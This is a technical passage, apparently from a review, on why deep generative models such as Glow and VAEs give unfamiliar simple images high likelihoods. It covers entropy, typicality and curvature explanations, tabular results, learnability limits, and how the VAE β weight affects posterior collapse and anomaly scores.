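Fu and colleagues evaluate the detector mainly by AUROC. In one test they treated each class of CIFAR-10 in turn as ID and the other nine as OOD. On raw pixels the detector averaged 0.680, and five neural-network detectors scored between 0.594 and 0.664. On their own, the distance to the mean scored 0.584 and the shell term 0.501. With features from a pretrained network the detector's average rose to 0.962, but for that result they also centred the data on a mixed sample of 100 ID and OOD images, which designers would not normally have. They report that the method is less effective when the ID and OOD data are both centred on the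 origin.

A high Overlap Index suggests that an input is in-distribution, whereas a high overlap coefficient between two lists of scores suggests that the detector separates them poorly. One could calculate this coefficient for any score, including the Overlap Index. *Interpreting alignment-free sequence comparison*, a study of ways to compare protein sequences, uses it to measure the overlap between the score histogram of true matches and that of all pairs, and treats a value close to 1 as a sign of poor predictions.

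## Why unfamiliar data can receive high likelihoods

### The reversal in image models

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one small Glow model on Fashion-MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. They then used each model to score held-out images from its training dataset and images of the same size from a dataset it had never seen. Both models assigned higher likelihoods to the images from the unfamiliar dataset, by more than one bit per dimension.

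| Glow trained on | Test images | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |

For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits per image. Histograms showed that SVHN scores were higher as a whole, so a few extreme images could not explain the difference in averages. A Glow trained on CelebA also gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CelebA. A Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave SVHN much higher likelihoods than ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 modestly higher ones. The reversal is not limited to flows, since PixelCNN and a VAE also gave MNIST higher likelihoods when trained on Fashion-MNIST, and SVHN higher likelihoods when trained on CIFAR-10.

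Training on the other dataset in each pair removes the reversal. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images, as Bishop would have expected, and a Glow trained on MNIST gave Fashion-MNIST images lower likelihoods than MNIST images. In each pair, the dataset with simpler images scores higher, whichever one the model was trained on.

Nalisnick and colleagues also looked for a cause inside Glow. Glow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent density and a log-determinant, and the log-determinant accounted for SVHN's higher likelihoods. However, SVHN still received higher likelihoods from a "constant-volume" Glow, whose log-determinant is the same for every image. SVHN's likelihoods were higher throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Blank images received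 the highest likelihoods of all, with a uniform grey image scoring 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

### Means, variances and curvature

Their explanation approximates the model's log-density by a quadratic around a point $x_0$. Let $p^*$ be the ID distribution and $q$ the OOD distribution, and suppose that both have their mean at $x_0$. The linear term then cancels, and the difference between the average scores is

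$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big\},$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. The second derivative measures how the log-density curves at $x_0$. If it curves downwards, as it does at a peak, then data that vary less around $x_0$ lose less and score higher on average.

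For the constant-volume Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues also assume that the covariance matrices are diagonal, meaning that pixels vary independently. The right-hand side then becomes a sum over the three colour channels. Each channel contributes SVHN's variance minus CIFAR-10's, multiplied by a number that depends on the network's weights but is never positive. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and variances summed over all positions, the channel variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN's variance is lower in all three channels, so the formula predicts a higher score for SVHN whatever the weights are.

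For example, suppose the ID data come from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the model has learned that density perfectly, and the OOD data come from a Gaussian with the same mean but a variance of 0.8 in every dimension. The quadratic approximation is exact in this case, and the OOD data have a higher log-likelihood by $\tfrac12\times3{,}072\times0.2\approx307$ nats on average.

The prediction fits several observations. ImageNet has a larger variance than SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a model trained on ImageNet assigns all three higher likelihoods than ImageNet itself. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the variance of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihoods of both rose.

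The assumptions are rough, though. A quadratic approximation around the average image may be inaccurate for real images, which lie far from that average. The means of CIFAR-10 and SVHN are close but not equal, differing by up to 38 grey levels out of 256. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the covariance matrices are not diagonal. The derivation also counts only Glow's convolution weights and ignores how each learned shift depends on the other half of the image, so the algebra does not fully support the claim that the result holds "whatever the weights are". The formula does not cover the ordinary Glow, whose layers also rescale their inputs.

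### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem need none of these assumptions. They start from an identity that holds for any data distribution $P$ with a density and any model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta(x)]=-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(P)=-\mathbb{E}_P[\log P(x)]$ measures how varied the data are. For pixel data, it is the average length of the shortest possible description of an image. Writing the identity once for each dataset and subtracting gives

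$$\text{mean ID score}-\text{mean OOD score}=H(\text{OOD})-H(\text{ID})+\mathrm{KL}(\text{OOD},\text{model})-\mathrm{KL}(\text{ID},\text{model}).$$

Likelihood-based detection requires the left-hand side to be positive. The third term helps because it grows as the model's density departs from the OOD distribution, but the first two terms do not depend on the model. If the OOD data have much lower entropy than the ID data, the total can be negative even though the model describes the ID data far better than the OOD data.

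A perfect fit to the ID data brings the last term to zero. The third term then becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{OOD},\text{ID})$, the divergence between the two data distributions, and the entropy difference stays as it was. So a perfect model still produces a reversal on average whenever

$$H(\text{ID})-H(\text{OOD})>\mathrm{KL}(\text{OOD},\text{ID}).$$

The two Gaussians satisfy this condition. The entropy of the OOD data is 343 nats lower and the divergence is 36 nats, so the difference is 307 nats, which matches the result of the curvature formula.

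A higher mean score for OOD inputs does not guarantee that the OOD input scores higher in most OOD-ID pairs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often it does. If the OOD mean is higher by $\mu$, and the variances of the ID and OOD scores sum to $\sigma^2$, then a random OOD input outscores a random ID input with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the Gaussian example, the variances are 1,536 and 983, and the bound gives a probability of at least 97%, so AUROC is at most 0.03.

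The averages for Glow put rough bounds on the terms for real images. A model's average description length cannot be shorter than the entropy, and the model trained on SVHN averages 2.057 bits per dimension on that dataset, so the entropy of SVHN is at most 2.057. The CIFAR-10 model averages 2.389 on SVHN, so its KL term is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore describes SVHN clearly worse than the SVHN model does, but the difference of 0.332 is small compared with the 1.407 bits per dimension between the two datasets under their own models. Nobody knows how much of the 1.407 is a difference in entropy and how much is imperfect fit, because entropy is very hard to estimate in so many dimensions, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem left such experiments to future work.

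The decomposition is an identity, so it holds whatever causes the reversal. It shows how plain data can receive high likelihoods, but not why a model trained only on animals and vehicles encodes house numbers so efficiently.

### High density and typicality

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation, based on the difference between density and probability. A region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume, and in high dimensions the volume can matter more than the density.

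A standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, is densest at the origin. At distance $r$ from the origin, the log-density is $r^2/2$ nats lower, or 392 nats at $r=28$. But the volume of a thin shell at that distance grows in proportion to $r^{783}$. The product of volume and density, $r^{783}e^{-r^2/2}$, peaks close to $r=\sqrt{784}=28$, and nearly all samples have a length between 25 and 31. The probability of drawing a sample within a distance of 20 from the origin is below $10^{-31}$.

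The typical set makes this precise. For single inputs, it contains every $x$ whose negative log-density is close to the entropy:

$$\big|-\log p(x)-H(p)\big|\le\epsilon .$$

For the Gaussian this is a thin shell around radius 28, which excludes the origin. If we think of the origin as a uniform grey image, the model gives that image the highest density but almost never generates it. Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that the same happens in deep models. Their Fashion-MNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but they never saw it generate one. They also never saw their CIFAR-10 model generate images resembling SVHN. For this reason, typicality tests reject inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones.

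Typicality explains how an input can have a high density and still be improbable. It cannot explain every failure, because it implies that OOD scores should be unusual for the model, and in two experiments they were not. The likelihoods of NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, matched those of Fashion-MNIST almost perfectly under a PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST. The likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peaked at nearly the same value as those of CelebA under a Glow trained on CelebA. These OOD images had unfamiliar content but typical likelihoods, so their scores overlapped with the ID scores without generally being higher.

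### Low-level features

Unfamiliar data may receive high likelihoods because of what the models learn. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and transformations from image to latent space that are not specific to the training set. Smooth surfaces and sharp edges occur in photographs of every subject, so a model that has learned to predict a pixel from its neighbours on CIFAR-10 can also do so on SVHN. SVHN's images of house numbers have large smooth areas, which make the prediction easier.

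Almost all of an image's log-likelihood comes from such details. The average CIFAR-10 test image takes about 10,600 bits to encode under Glow, while specifying which of the ten classes it belongs to takes at most 3.3 bits. A model could therefore fail to capture the class and hardly lose any log-likelihood. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem cite a similar finding by Schirrmeister and colleagues for convolutional networks in general. That finding led to a detector based on hierarchical likelihood ratios.

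In terms of the entropy decomposition, low-level features explain why $\mathrm{KL}(\text{OOD},\text{model})$ is small, so the two explanations are compatible. However, they have different implications for whether a better model would help. If the entropy difference is the main cause of the reversal, no improvement in fit will remove it. But if the main cause is the model's reliance on local detail, a model that captured the content of images should give house numbers a much lower density.

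Existing evidence only partly separates the explanations. Pulling pixels towards grey reduces both their variance and their entropy, the latter by one bit per dimension for each halving of contrast, so this experiment supports the curvature and entropy explanations equally. Comparing models is more informative because a dataset's entropy is the same whichever model is used. If two models trained on the same data, in the same representation, separate the same OOD images differently, the difference must come from the KL terms. Nalisnick and colleagues found such a difference in 2019, when PixelCNN and the VAE showed a less dramatic overlap between CelebA and the CIFAR datasets than Glow did, so the entropy difference cannot be the whole explanation in that case.

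A better test would rearrange the pixels of every OOD image in the same random order before scoring it. This would not change the entropy of the OOD data. The total variance in each colour channel would also stay the same, so the curvature formula would predict almost the same score. The low-level explanation predicts a large drop, since neighbouring pixels would no longer resemble each other. To isolate imperfect fit, one could train a model on samples from a distribution whose density is known and compare the learned scores with the true ones. If OOD data scored higher than in-distribution data only under the learned model, imperfect fit would be the cause.

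### Where reversal is rare

Tables of measurements, such as medical records or sensor readings, offer a contrast with images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested NICE, an early constant-volume flow, on all 47 tabular datasets in the ADBench collection. They trained it on half of the normal rows in each table and used the likelihood to separate the other half from the anomalies.

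AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one of the 47 datasets, yeast (0.465), and below 0.6 on five. The average of 0.858 was the highest of the 14 methods compared. For images, Kim and colleagues cite an earlier AUROC of 0.064 with Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

They count a failure as "counterintuitive" only if most other detectors do better than the flow by a clear margin. Yeast does not qualify, because only 7 of the 13 competitors did better, one of them by just 0.0002, and 8 of the 13 also scored below 0.5. This definition separates a weakness of likelihoods from a dataset that is hard for every method. Yeast is still a reversal in the ordinary sense, but even counting it, reversal occurred in only one of 47 cases.

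Overlap remains common in tabular data. Kim and colleagues note that Kirichenko and colleagues found substantial overlap on two tabular datasets, though OOD scores were lower on average. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.858 would mean an overlap coefficient of about 0.45.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from images partly to the number of dimensions. Most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the dimensions are independent and each gives the OOD data a slightly higher score on average, the gap between the mean total scores grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, but the spread grows only with the square root of that number. With the Gaussians described earlier, AUROC is 0.37 in 10 dimensions, about 0.13 in 100 and practically zero in 3,072. Kim and colleagues prove a more general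 version, in which dimensions within the same block may depend on each other.

They tested this by reducing images to a smaller number of roughly independent components before training a flow:

| ID / OOD | AUROC, 1,024 components | AUROC, 30 components |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |
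| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.862 |

Fewer dimensions weaken the reversal, but they also weaken detection where it worked. All the results move towards 0.5, and no reversed pair crosses it. Low dimensionality can explain why tabular data lacks the extreme failures seen with images, but not why the flow does well on tabular data.

The other reason is correlation between features. Kim and colleagues estimate each dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary, and compare it with the number of features. For CIFAR-10 the estimate is 11 out of 3,072, or 0.4%. For the tables they list, the percentage ranges from 39% to 81%. Columns such as age and blood pressure are less correlated than neighbouring pixels, so a flow has less generic structure to learn and transfer to the anomalies. The same flow also did well on most of ten image and text datasets that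 another network had first converted into summary features. These features are less correlated than pixels, but they also represent content directly, so this result doesn't show which of the two properties matters.

The kind of anomaly may also contribute. In the image experiments, the OOD data come from a separate dataset of plainer images. Anomalies in a table may instead be more scattered than the normal rows, in which case the entropy difference would make them easier to detect.

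### Limits that remain with a perfect density

Changes of coordinates such as gamma correction can reorder the densities of continuous inputs, and Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change can make all the densities equal. For a single variable, using the cumulative distribution function as the new coordinate makes the distribution uniform. Under a standard normal, 0 has a much higher density than 4, but after this change both have a density of 1. The same method works in many dimensions, one coordinate at a time. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can then distinguish between any two inputs.

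Le Lan and Dinh also prove that stretching a single coordinate can give every point any desired density above some positive minimum. Fixing the overall distribution, for instance by requiring it to be Gaussian, does not prevent changes to individual points' densities, because in two or more dimensions a continuous transformation can exchange the densities of any two points and leave the distribution unchanged.

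These proofs show that no general guarantee exists. They do not show that pixel values are a bad choice of coordinates or that SVHN will receive higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. But nobody chose pixel values so that novel images would have low density. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, most pixels are shades of black spread over a volume of 1,000 in colour space, while about one pixel in 1,000 is white and all the white pixels lie within a volume of 1. Black and white then have the same density, so a density threshold cannot single out the white pixels, which any viewer would pick as the anomalies.

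Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the reversal to the models instead. They assume that the relevant OOD data lie outside the support of the ID distribution, the region where its density is positive. A perfect model would then give every OOD input a density of zero, and detection would be flawless. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of this argument. If the supports were separate and the model were perfect, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{OOD},\text{model})$ would be infinite. The measured scores are far from consistent with this, so imperfect fit may well be part of the cause.

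*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates how a poorly fitted model can give unfamiliar data high likelihood. In its example, a model too simple for its data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its density is highest at 0, which is highly atypical of the data. Fitting a single Gaussian to two tight clusters at −1 and 1 would have this result. However, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a more general outlier test worked well with the same kinds of model, so the failure of plain likelihood is not clear evidence that the models are badly wrong.

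Le Lan and Dinh dispute the assumption of separate supports, because adding any Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. This objection is weak on its own. If the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level and an OOD image differs from every ID image by ten levels in each pixel value, its log-density is about 150,000 nats lower than an ID image's, far more than any plausible entropy difference could offset.

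Rare events are a more serious difficulty. Suppose the source of CIFAR-10 would occasionally produce an SVHN house number, with probability $w$. The true density is then at least $w$ times the density of SVHN, so $\mathrm{KL}(\text{OOD},\text{ID})$ is at most $\log(1/w)$. If SVHN's entropy is lower by 0.3 bits per dimension, or 922 bits per image, a probability of $2^{-900}$ is enough for the average house number to outscore the average CIFAR-10 image under the perfect density. No training set could show whether house numbers are that rare or entirely absent. Every model that researchers have tested fits its data imperfectly, but removing the misfit would guarantee correct detection only on the assumption that house numbers are absent, which nobody can check.

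Zhang and colleagues prove that no detection method is guaranteed to perform better than chance without some assumption about the OOD data. For example, a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs will catch no OOD inputs if they all fall in the region it accepts.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) do not require perfect detection. They call the task learnable if some algorithm, given more and more ID examples, approaches the best AUROC of any ranking available to it, at a common rate for every allowed pair of ID and OOD distributions. They prove that this is impossible when all pairs are allowed, because some of the distributions overlap. Suppose the ID data follow a standard normal and the OOD data are normal with the same mean. If the OOD standard deviation is 0.5, the best ranking treats values far from zero as more likely to be ID,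 but if it is 2, the best ranking treats values near zero that way. The training examples are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can approach both rankings.

Even when ID and OOD data do not overlap, OOD detection is not always learnable. For rankings based on fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues find that it is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the guarantee applies as the amount of training data grows without limit, so it is of little help with 50,000 images. They also find cases where detection is learnable, including for images whose content and style differ clearly from the training data, but conclude that a single algorithm should not be expected to work everywhere.

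### Overlap in the data and overlap in the score

If ID and OOD sources can produce the same images, no score can separate those images by source. The best possible detector would use the ratio $p_{\text{ID}}(x)/p_{\text{OOD}}(x)$, which requires knowing both densities. Bishop's rule replaces the denominator with a constant, so ID and OOD scores can overlap even when the two sources have no images in common.

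The 784-dimensional Gaussian gives an extreme case. Suppose it is the ID distribution, and each OOD vector has a length drawn from the same distribution as the ID lengths, with 784 coordinates of equal magnitude and random signs. The ID and OOD data do not overlap, because an ID vector has coordinates of exactly equal magnitude with probability zero. But the Gaussian density depends only on length, so the ID and OOD log-likelihoods have the same distribution. Their overlap coefficient is 1 and the AUROC is 0.5, even though the model's density is exactly the ID density. Scoring vectors by the variation in magnitude among their coordinates would separate every ID vector from every OOD vector.

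Something similar happens with real images. People can easily tell the faces in CelebA from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, yet the likelihoods Glow assigns to the two datasets match almost perfectly. That match must come almost entirely from the likelihood score rather than from any similarity between the images.

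## What the weight on the latent penalty changes in a model

The weight β determines how much a VAE's latent variables record about an image and how much detail the model treats as noise. For a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder, we can calculate exactly how β affects ID and OOD scores.

### β as the price of information

Training minimises $D+\beta R$, so an extra nat of rate lowers the objective only if it reduces the distortion by more than β nats. Park, Adosoglou and Pardalos (2020), in *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection*, describe β as the negative slope of the curve that gives the lowest achievable distortion at each rate. As β increases, the optimal rate falls, the encoder's distributions move closer to the prior, and the reconstructions lose detail.

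A single Gaussian variable with variance $\lambda$ shows how this works. Suppose the decoder adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance $s^2$ to its prediction. With $R$ nats of rate, the lowest achievable mean squared error is $\lambda e^{-2R}$, which contributes $\lambda e^{-2R}/(2s^2)$ to the distortion. A little more rate then reduces the distortion by $\lambda e^{-2R}/s^2$ nats per nat. The optimum is where this saving has fallen to β, so the remaining error is $\beta s^2$ and the rate is

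$$R=\tfrac12\log\frac{\lambda}{\beta s^2}.$$

The reduction in distortion per added nat is greatest at zero rate, where it is $\lambda/s^2$. If $\lambda/s^2$ is less than β, the best rate is zero and the encoder's distribution equals the prior for every input, which is posterior collapse. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, find that a linear VAE reaches the optimal rate-distortion curve when it has unlimited training data.

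Alemi and colleagues observed a sharp transition in a deep VAE with an autoregressive decoder, trained on black-and-white MNIST digits. At β = 0.1, the rate was 156 nats, the distortion was 4.8 nats, and the reconstructions were nearly perfect. At β = 1, the rate was 6.2 and the distortion was 74.1. Reconstructed digits kept their class and stroke width but not their exact shape. At β = 1.1, the rate fell to 0.0004 and the distortion rose to 80.6. The reconstructions no longer depended on the input, so the model could reconstruct an 8 as a 3.

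Such a small increase in β had a large effect because giving up the last 6.2 nats of rate raised the distortion by only 6.5 nats, or about 1.05 nats per nat of rate. Keeping that information therefore slightly improves the training objective at β = 1 and slightly worsens it at β = 1.1, although the two models have almost the same ELBO. An autoregressive decoder can predict each pixel from the previous ones, so the latent variables reduce its distortion only a little.

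A higher β also widens the encoder's distributions, since the rate is zero only when each latent variable has variance 1. *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-off in VAE-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Senellart, Solal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the decoder must then reconstruct an image well from a wide range of codes, which makes the decoder smoother. In the paper's VAEs for brain scans, raising β from 1 to 50 increased the mean squared error on healthy scans from 0.00114 to 0.00126. The paper uses "posterior collapse" to mean that encoder variances shrink to zero, the opposite of its usual meaning.

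### Equivalence with the decoder's noise variance

If the decoder is Gaussian with fixed variance $s^2$ and mean $f(z)$, the distortion of an image with $d$ dimensions is

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{2s^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\|x-f(z)\|^2+\frac d2\log(2\pi s^2).$$

Dividing the whole objective by β does not change which encoder and decoder minimise it, and gives

$$\frac{D(x)+\beta R(x)}{\beta}=\frac{1}{2\beta s^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\|x-f(z)\|^2+R(x)+\text{constant}.$$

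This is the objective of an ordinary VAE whose decoder has variance $\beta s^2$, apart from a constant that does not depend on the networks. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) add in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that the two versions take identical training steps with an adjusted learning rate. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020) state in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* that a β-VAE with unit variance corresponds to a variance of $\beta/2$, but their loss functions imply β.

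A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the noise variance, the pixel scale, and whether the code sums or averages the squared error over dimensions. Rybkin and colleagues found that common implementations average it. For a CIFAR-10 image, averaging the error while summing the rate multiplies the effective β by 3,072, the number of dimensions in the image.

The equivalence changes if the decoder learns its variance. Rybkin and colleagues show that, for given networks, the best shared variance equals the mean squared error per dimension. Raising β then creates a feedback effect, because it lowers the rate, which increases the error and therefore the learned variance, and a larger variance reduces how much each extra nat of rate can lower the reconstruction loss. A decoder that reproduces continuous data exactly can also drive the variance to zero and the density to infinity.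 Rybkin and colleagues found that training was stable with a single shared variance but needed a lower limit on the variance when each pixel had its own. With well-fitted variances, they obtained the best generated images at β = 1.

Non-Gaussian decoders generally have no noise variance that could absorb β. Dividing the distortion by β amounts to raising the decoder's probabilities to the power $1/\beta$, after which they no longer sum to one. For a Gaussian of fixed variance, the factor that restores normalization is the same for every prediction. For a black-and-white pixel, it depends on the predicted probability. At β = 2, the powers sum to 1.41 if the prediction is 0.5 and to 1.26 if it is 0.9. Changing β is therefore not equivalent to changing a noise variance in the VAEs of Xiao and colleagues, whose decoders output a probability for each of 256 pixel values. Latent variables can still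 collapse in such models. Sicks and Korn (2020), in *A Generalised Linear Model Framework for β-Variational Autoencoders*, extend the analysis of collapse to a family of decoder distributions that includes the Gaussian and the black-and-white case.

### A linear VAE with two directions

In a linear VAE, the decoder's prediction is a linear function of the latent variables. Lucas and colleagues prove that its best solution is that of probabilistic principal component analysis, a Gaussian model built from the directions in which the data vary most. Along each principal direction, the model's variance is the noise variance $\beta s^2$ plus whatever the latent variable adds. If the data variance $\lambda_i$ exceeds $\beta s^2$, the latent variable makes up the difference. If not, the best it can do is add nothing, and it collapses. With enough latent variables, the model's variance in direction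 $i$ is therefore

$$v_i=\max(\lambda_i,\ \beta s^2).$$

Suppose the ID data have mean zero and vary in two directions, a wide one with variance 4 and a narrow one with variance 0.01. "Simple" OOD data have the same mean and variances of 0.5 and 0.001, so they vary less in both directions. "Rough" OOD data have a variance of 1 in both, which means less variation in the wide direction but a standard deviation ten times too large in the narrow one. For test data with variances $u_i$, the average score is

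$$-\tfrac12\sum_i\left[\log(2\pi v_i)+\frac{u_i}{v_i}\right].$$

The table compares two noise variances, each used both in training and in scoring.

| | $\beta s^2=0.01$ | $\beta s^2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model variances | 4 and 0.01 | 4 and 1 |
| Average rate on ID data (nats) | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| Average ID score (nats) | −1.23 | −3.04 |
| Standard deviation of ID scores (nats) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Simple average minus ID average (nats) | +0.89 | +0.44 |
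| Rough average minus ID average (nats) | −49.1 | −0.12 |
| AUROC, simple data | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| AUROC, rough data | 0.91 | 0.59 |

With a noise variance of 0.01, the model matches the ID density exactly, yet the simple data score higher than the ID data. Raising the noise variance to 1 halves this advantage in nats, but it also narrows the spread of the ID scores, so the advantage falls only from 0.89 to 0.63 standard deviations of those scores. The simple data still score higher, and the overlap coefficient rises from about a third to about a half. The rough data's deficit nearly disappears because it came from the narrow direction, where the model's variance is now 1. Raising the noise variance also lowers the average ID score by 1.8 nats.

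No other weight removes the reversal. The wide direction contributes 0.4375 nats to the simple data's advantage for any $\beta s^2$ up to 4. Above 4, both latent variables have collapsed, and the score depends only on distance from the mean. Raising the weight further shrinks all differences between scores by the same factor, which leaves AUROC unchanged. Lowering $\beta s^2$ below 0.01 doesn't change the model's density and only raises the rate, by 2.3 nats for each tenfold reduction. Once $\beta s^2$ exceeds 1.32, there is also a new reversal, in which the rough data score higher than the ID data on average.

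As with the Gaussians described earlier, these gaps matter more in higher dimensions. With 1,000 independent copies of this pair of directions and $\beta s^2=1$, the simple data would score 442 nats above the ID data on average, and the rough data 120 nats below. The standard deviation of the ID scores would be about 22 nats, so the rough data would be easy to detect despite the tiny gap in each pair, and the simple data would almost always outscore the ID data.

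Learning the noise variance changes the β at which a latent variable collapses. With one latent variable, an ordinary VAE would learn a noise variance of 0.01, the variance of the direction it cannot encode. The feedback described above raises the learned variance to 0.02 at β = 1.5 and 0.1 at β = 1.9, and the latent variable collapses at β = 1.995. With $s^2$ fixed at 0.01, collapse would require β = 400. Rescaling the data would change the threshold for the fixed variance but not the one for the learned variance.

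The example shows how a heavier weight can make ID and OOD scores more alike without making ID data score higher. It assumes Gaussian data, a shared mean and aligned directions. In a deep VAE, the decoder can bend and stretch the latent space, so the model's density no longer depends on the data variances alone. OOD images may also fall in regions where the encoder approximates the posterior badly.

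### Collapse thresholds in deep networks and finite datasets

The linear model does predict when deep VAEs collapse completely. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse nonlinear VAEs with Gaussian decoders. They conclude that the fully collapsed solution is stable when $\beta s^2$ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary most. "Stable" means that no small change to the encoder or decoder improves the objective, so a better solution could still exist further away. The derivation also treats the data as Gaussian.

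Their experiments still support the threshold. For CIFAR-10 images reduced to 8 by 8 greyscale pixels, the predicted critical noise variance was 23.78, and the measured rate reached zero at about that value. A convolutional β-VAE on Fashion-MNIST, with $s^2=1$, collapsed near the predicted β of 22.15. These values depend on the pixel scale, and dividing the Fashion-MNIST pixels by ten would lower the threshold to 0.22. By contrast, *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) reports an abrupt loss of information for β above 1 in linear-Gaussian simulations. With a fixed noise variance, the threshold would be 1 only if the largest data variance equalled $s^2$, so it is not a general rule.

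Partial collapse is harder to predict in nonlinear networks. Whether a collapsed latent variable would become useful again depends on the structure that the active variables leave unexplained, not only on the variances of the original data (Li, 2026, *Residual spectral instabilities in representation learning*). The threshold is set by the strongest correlation that any function of the input has with the remaining reconstruction errors, at given values of the active variables. Reactivating the variable is worthwhile when the noise variance is below this threshold. In a linear VAE, the threshold is the largest data variance among the directions not yet encoded. Li trained a nonlinear VAE with four latent variables on eight-dimensional synthetic data and increased the noise variance, and the variables collapsed one by one near the estimated thresholds. The theory covers only small changes around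 a given solution, so it does not predict which solution training will reach.

Experiments by Lucas and colleagues show how much that can matter. They counted a latent variable as collapsed if its rate stayed below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of inputs. On CelebA, 81%, 3%, 33% and 0% of variables collapsed at fixed noise variances of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, whereas the linear rule predicts a steady decrease. On MNIST, where the VAE learned its noise variance, 74% of variables collapsed when the variance started at 10 and 27% when it started at 0.001. The final noise variances were similar, at 1.32 and 1.21, so the number of active variables depended on the course of training as well as the final noise level.

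The size of the training set matters too. Ichikawa and Hukushima study a linear β-VAE with $s^2=1$ on data that consist of one signal direction plus background noise. The number of examples and the number of dimensions both grow without limit, in a fixed ratio. If the signal adds variance $\rho$ to a background variance of $\eta$, collapse is unavoidable once

$$\beta\ge\rho+\eta,$$

however many examples are available. Since $\rho+\eta$ is the largest data variance, this agrees with the linear rule. Below the threshold, a larger β means that the VAE needs more examples per dimension before it recovers any of the signal. With too small a weight and too few examples, it fits the background noise instead.

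The best weight β for recovering the signal also depends on the amount of data. With unlimited data, it equals the background variance $\eta$. In one example with $\eta=1$, however, β = 1.5 gave a lower error than β = 1 when there were between about 1 and 2.6 examples per dimension. High rates require relatively large datasets, so the extra information that a lower β puts in the codes may not reflect real structure.

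These results rest on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but simulations with 5,000 dimensions matched them closely. Ichikawa and Hukushima also trained nonlinear VAEs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and judged the quality of the generated images. Larger training sets raised the collapse threshold for β and brought the best β closer to the estimated background noise, as the theory predicts.

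### A weight in training and a weight in the score

For a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance, scoring images by $-D-\beta R$ ranks them exactly as the ELBO of the same networks with noise variance $\beta s^2$ does, because the two scores differ only by a positive factor and a constant. The two-direction example therefore had the weight in both training and scoring. Separating the two, with $s^2=0.01$, shows which one was responsible for the changes:

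| β in training | Score | Simple average minus ID average | Rough average minus ID average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Likelihood, noise variance 0.01 | +0.89 | −49.1 |
| 100 | Likelihood, noise variance 1 | +0.44 | −0.12 |
| 100 | Likelihood, noise variance 0.01 | +1.03 | −49.0 |
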